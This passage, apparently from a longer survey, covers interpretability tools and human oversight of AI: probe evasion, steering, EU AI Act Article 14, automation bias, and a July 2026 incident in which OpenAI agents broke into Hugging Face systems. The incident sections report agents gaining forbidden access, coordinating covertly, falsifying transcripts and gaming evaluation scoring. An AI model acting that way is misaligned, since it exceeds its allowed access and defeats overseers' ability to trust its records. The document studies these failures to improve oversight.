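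Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept instead of adding it, using the projection from steering only while the model trains. Unlike subtracting the concept from the gradient, which failed for McGrath, projection removes the concept from what later layers receive. It also blocks any gradient along that direction from reaching earlier layers. The model therefore has to fit the data in some other way. This helps if it can learn the intended lesson, but if the data strongly favors the unwanted concept, the model may learn to represent that concept along a different direction. Goodfire lists this method and preventative steering among the inspirations for its own work.

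### Whether other tools still work

Most of these experiments checked for damage by fitting another probe. This is a reasonable start but a narrow test of whether people can still read the model, because a new linear probe is the same kind of tool as the one used in training and needs labelled examples of the failure. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such examples and would have to use something like a natural language autoencoder. That auditor can't infer from a good result with a new probe that the autoencoder's descriptions are still accurate.

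Some evidence suggests that damage can spread to tools not used in training. Wong and colleagues also trained models against a language model that judged their answers. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and that of three other language models the trained models had never encountered fell by 30% to 34%. These judges read text, not activations, and stronger judges might have held up better. But the result is a warning to developers who plan to train with one tool and test with another, because tools from different companies can share a weakness.

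Ordinary training can also make a probe less accurate. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for coding lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, even though the reward did not use the probe. A probe refitted during training fell only to 0.792. Experiments on training against probes therefore need a comparison model that has had the same amount of ordinary training. Without one, researchers could blame the use of internal signals for damage that ordinary training would have caused anyway.

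## Whether people can use either approach to stop and correct failures

A probe that still works after training is useful only if somebody sees its alarm, takes it seriously and has the authority to act on it. There is much less evidence about how people use such tools than about the tools themselves. Much of the evidence about use comes from hospitals and public offices whose staff did not examine a network's internals.

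### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company supplying it) must deliver the system in a form that lets overseers do five things. The right-hand column below adds ways a network's internals might help.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible use of internals |
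|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Probes and white-box monitors |
| Stay aware that they may rely too much on its output | None directly |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations drawn from activations |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | None needed |
| Intervene while it runs, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Steering, though a stop button needs no internals |

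Under the list in Article 14, overseers must be able both to understand a system and to intervene in it, so a provider can't comply by offering only a better explanation or only a stop button. But the law doesn't require anyone to read or steer activations. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might take into account, and it requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

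The duty does not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed its original start date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself. The amending law on EUR-Lex sets a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

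Systems on the market before those dates do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A provider that fixes a fault by significantly redesigning an old system could therefore face obligations it would have avoided by leaving the fault alone.

### When oversight exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) collects cases in which people were formally in charge of automated decisions but had little effect on them.

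Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

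Understanding the software better would not have solved either problem, because the Polish advisers lacked time and support, and the Australian staff had a reason not to look for errors. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when their staff rely heavily on its suggestions.

Even people with time and authority may defer to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as overtrust in AI outputs. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS summarises, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

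### Explanations and missed errors

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, when it should help people notice the mistake. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases included a recommendation from a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. The clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that was easy to understand but contained little information.

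The EDPS concludes that simple explanations may encourage people to rely on a system too much. But its summary doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the bad recommendation, so it is stronger evidence that these explanations failed to protect the clinicians than that they caused the harm. Other research has found that explanations can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how faithfully they describe the model.

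Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and that these are the results with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that staff reject | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff catch | 60 | 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 880 | 910 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 40 | 70 |

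The explanations improve the final decisions, but staff now miss 70 of the system's errors instead of 40. Anyone testing an interpretability tool for oversight should therefore report how well people do when the model is wrong.

The clinicians saw explanations of recommendations, so the result may not apply to readings of a network's activations. Researchers should run a similar test on natural language autoencoders, whose fluent descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

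Better information also won't help if people have other priorities. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

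### Giving people a slider

Steering lets people test an explanation instead of only judging whether it sounds right. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's activations into features. Participants saw example images for each feature, and a ranking by attribution:

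attribution = feature's activation × (change in model's score ÷ change in that activation)

If the score were a linear function of the activations, this would be exactly the amount by which it fell when someone removed the feature. In a real network it is only an estimate. A slider let participants check it by changing m:

new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it.

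Each session took about 40 minutes and had two tasks. In one, words placed over a picture caused the model to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman pushed the model's guess about the person's job towards lower-status work. In both tasks, participants worked with the explanations first and got the sliders later.

| | Words over picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the failure | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
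| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction by steering | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The participants' reasons for trusting the tool also changed. Before steering, the two who expressed strong trust said the explanations were plausible and consistent. After steering, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Three wanted more evidence before relying on it, such as results on a full set of test images.

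This seems a better basis for trust, but the success rate is weak evidence about oversight in practice. Labarta and colleagues chose failures that were easy to see and showed the correct label beside each image. People overseeing a working system usually don't have that label. Steering also always came second, so practice may explain some of the change.

One participant corrected the first failure after four attempts without recognising what was wrong or which feature was responsible. Another called a successful correction "proof" of the explanation. Wang and Veitch's experiment with random attention heads gives a reason to doubt that, because a change in the wrong place can also produce the right answer. Still, five of the eight participants pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked.

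Seven of the eight participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three worried that a correction to one image might not work on the next. Two thought strong steering could damage the model's general performance. One participant suggested displaying a global score beside each change, so that users could see how much a local repair worsened performance elsewhere.

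Only one participant understood what the slider did. Others thought it adjusted the model's weights or fine-tuned the model. In a real service, an operator with that misunderstanding could think a temporary change was permanent.

### Interventions with a beginning and an end

Work on interface design offers a partial remedy. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses "intervention" for a temporary change after which the system returns to normal. A permanent change is a reconfiguration, and an emergency stop shuts down the whole process.

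Herrmann gives the example of a truck's automatic brake assistant, which may brake unnecessarily when cars join the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A better control would suspend it for a set time and signal when it was active again.

Herrmann lists requirements for an interface that supports such interventions:

- People can easily find the information they need to decide whether to intervene and what the effects might be.
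- Everyone affected can tell when the intervention starts and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use.
- People can end the intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects.
- The system records interventions and their effects, and staff can add their reasons.

These proposals concern cars, warehouses and industrial machinery, not the internals of neural networks, but they are useful for thinking about steering. A steering vector with an expiry time is an intervention in Herrmann's sense. If an operator leaves it on indefinitely, it becomes a reconfiguration, and perhaps nobody approved it as one. Editing the weights is a reconfiguration from the start.

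Undoing the effects of an intervention may also be harder than ending it, because turning off steering doesn't reverse what the model did while steered. If a steered model deleted a company's files, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in one of Anthropic's invented scenarios, the operator would need backups of the files as well as a way to restore the model.

Staff can also use the record to find interventions they keep repeating, which probably mean the system needs a permanent correction. For example, an operator who has to steer a model away from flattery every week should look for the cause in its training.

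The idea of an intervention interface dates from 2017, and Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete one. The benefits are therefore untested and would be hard to test in a laboratory, because interventions respond to rare and unexpected problems.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The technical report OpenAI published afterwards records several earlier warnings.

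| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating unexpectedly and gaining forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know of the agents' message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop the run |
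| 5 July | Monitoring raised another alert, after an outage | Staff took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, six days after the break-in ended | Staff informed Hugging Face and began containment the next day |

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation without steering the agents or reading their activations. People had noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, and on 5 July they took a compromised service offline within a day. But they lacked a correct understanding of the warnings and a way to communicate it to the people in charge. The 27 June alert may have been easy to dismiss because it came from a cybersecurity test, where some behaviour is supposed to look like an attack.

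OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents lacked the automatic review that the company uses in its public services. OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. It estimates that the monitor it now runs on the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

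A day's warning would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June. The company now plans to notify staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and to pause the activity if nobody can respond fast enough. The pause could matter more than the extra monitor, because the agents would no longer keep running when staff are slow to respond.

### What the investigators had

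METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work there, spread over three visits. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

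The three investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". This exposed the investigators themselves to automation bias. The records also missed a small part of the activity, and agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

Both main sources of evidence were text. METR concluded from what the agents wrote and did that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. In its own assessment of Claude incidents, Anthropic also used readings of activations, but gave them less weight than other evidence. METR also ran experiments with about $400,000 in free API credits, which normally give access to a model's outputs but not to its activations or weights.

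The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove the cause. Investigators can't answer these questions from text alone and would probably have to rerun the model and compare versions saved during training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

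The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This is one likely cause of the breach. Engineers can correct those rewards without using the model's internals, but they still have to check whether the behavior has stopped. According to the same article, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

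OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to thirty extracts of raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

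A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

### Who may read, who may change and who checks

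OpenAI trained the agents, ran the evaluation, judged the alerts and controlled the evidence, which leaves few people able to challenge a mistake.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles. A clerk who must approve every decision is like a gate, because nothing happens without them. Someone who watches a system that runs by itself, and can step in, is like a switch. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is the second role, so a clerk who approves everything is part of the process but isn't overseeing it. Oversight also requires preparation and a real ability to reduce risk, they argue.

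One person can both run a process and judge it, but running it makes it harder to judge critically. So an engineer who chooses a steering vector should not be the only person who decides whether it worked. A colleague should also check the vector with held-out tests.

Where separate roles are impractical, Baum and Laux suggest adding independent checks at other levels. One person might watch individual decisions, another might look for patterns across many decisions, and a third might check compliance with the rules. In a company that steers its chatbot, the second person could compare the chatbot with an unsteered copy, and the third could check that somebody had authorised the steering vector.

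Overseers can also lose their independence when their judgement depends on the system. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who has used an AI warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of danger. Overseers who rely on a natural language autoencoder could have a similar problem, because it consists of two modified copies of the model they are trying to judge. Such overseers also need evidence from elsewhere, such as behavioural tests or a search of the training data.

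Most organisations that use AI can't make these checks themselves. A bank that uses a model through the developer's online service normally sees only its inputs and outputs, so it can disregard an answer or stop using the service but can't inspect or change the network. Its overseers depend on whatever readings and controls the provider supplies. Wider access to weights would make checking easier but also increase the risk of theft or misuse. Providers could instead let a few outside auditors work on their premises, as OpenAI did with METR, and give them access to the model's internals as well as transcripts.

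Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who may approve a change to a model. Its only two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A useful log of changes to internals would record the exact model version, what changed, who asked for the change and why, who approved it, when it should end, how to reverse it, and the results of those held-out tests. Neither the engineer nor the model should be able to alter the log, since agents falsified some of the transcripts in the OpenAI case.

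Requiring two people to agree could be dangerous in an emergency if it delayed a stop. Companies could let any responder pause a system alone but require a second person's approval to restart it or change it permanently. Under that rule, the on-call staff at OpenAI could have paused the evaluation on 27 June while they found out what the alert meant, and a second person would have had to approve restarting it.
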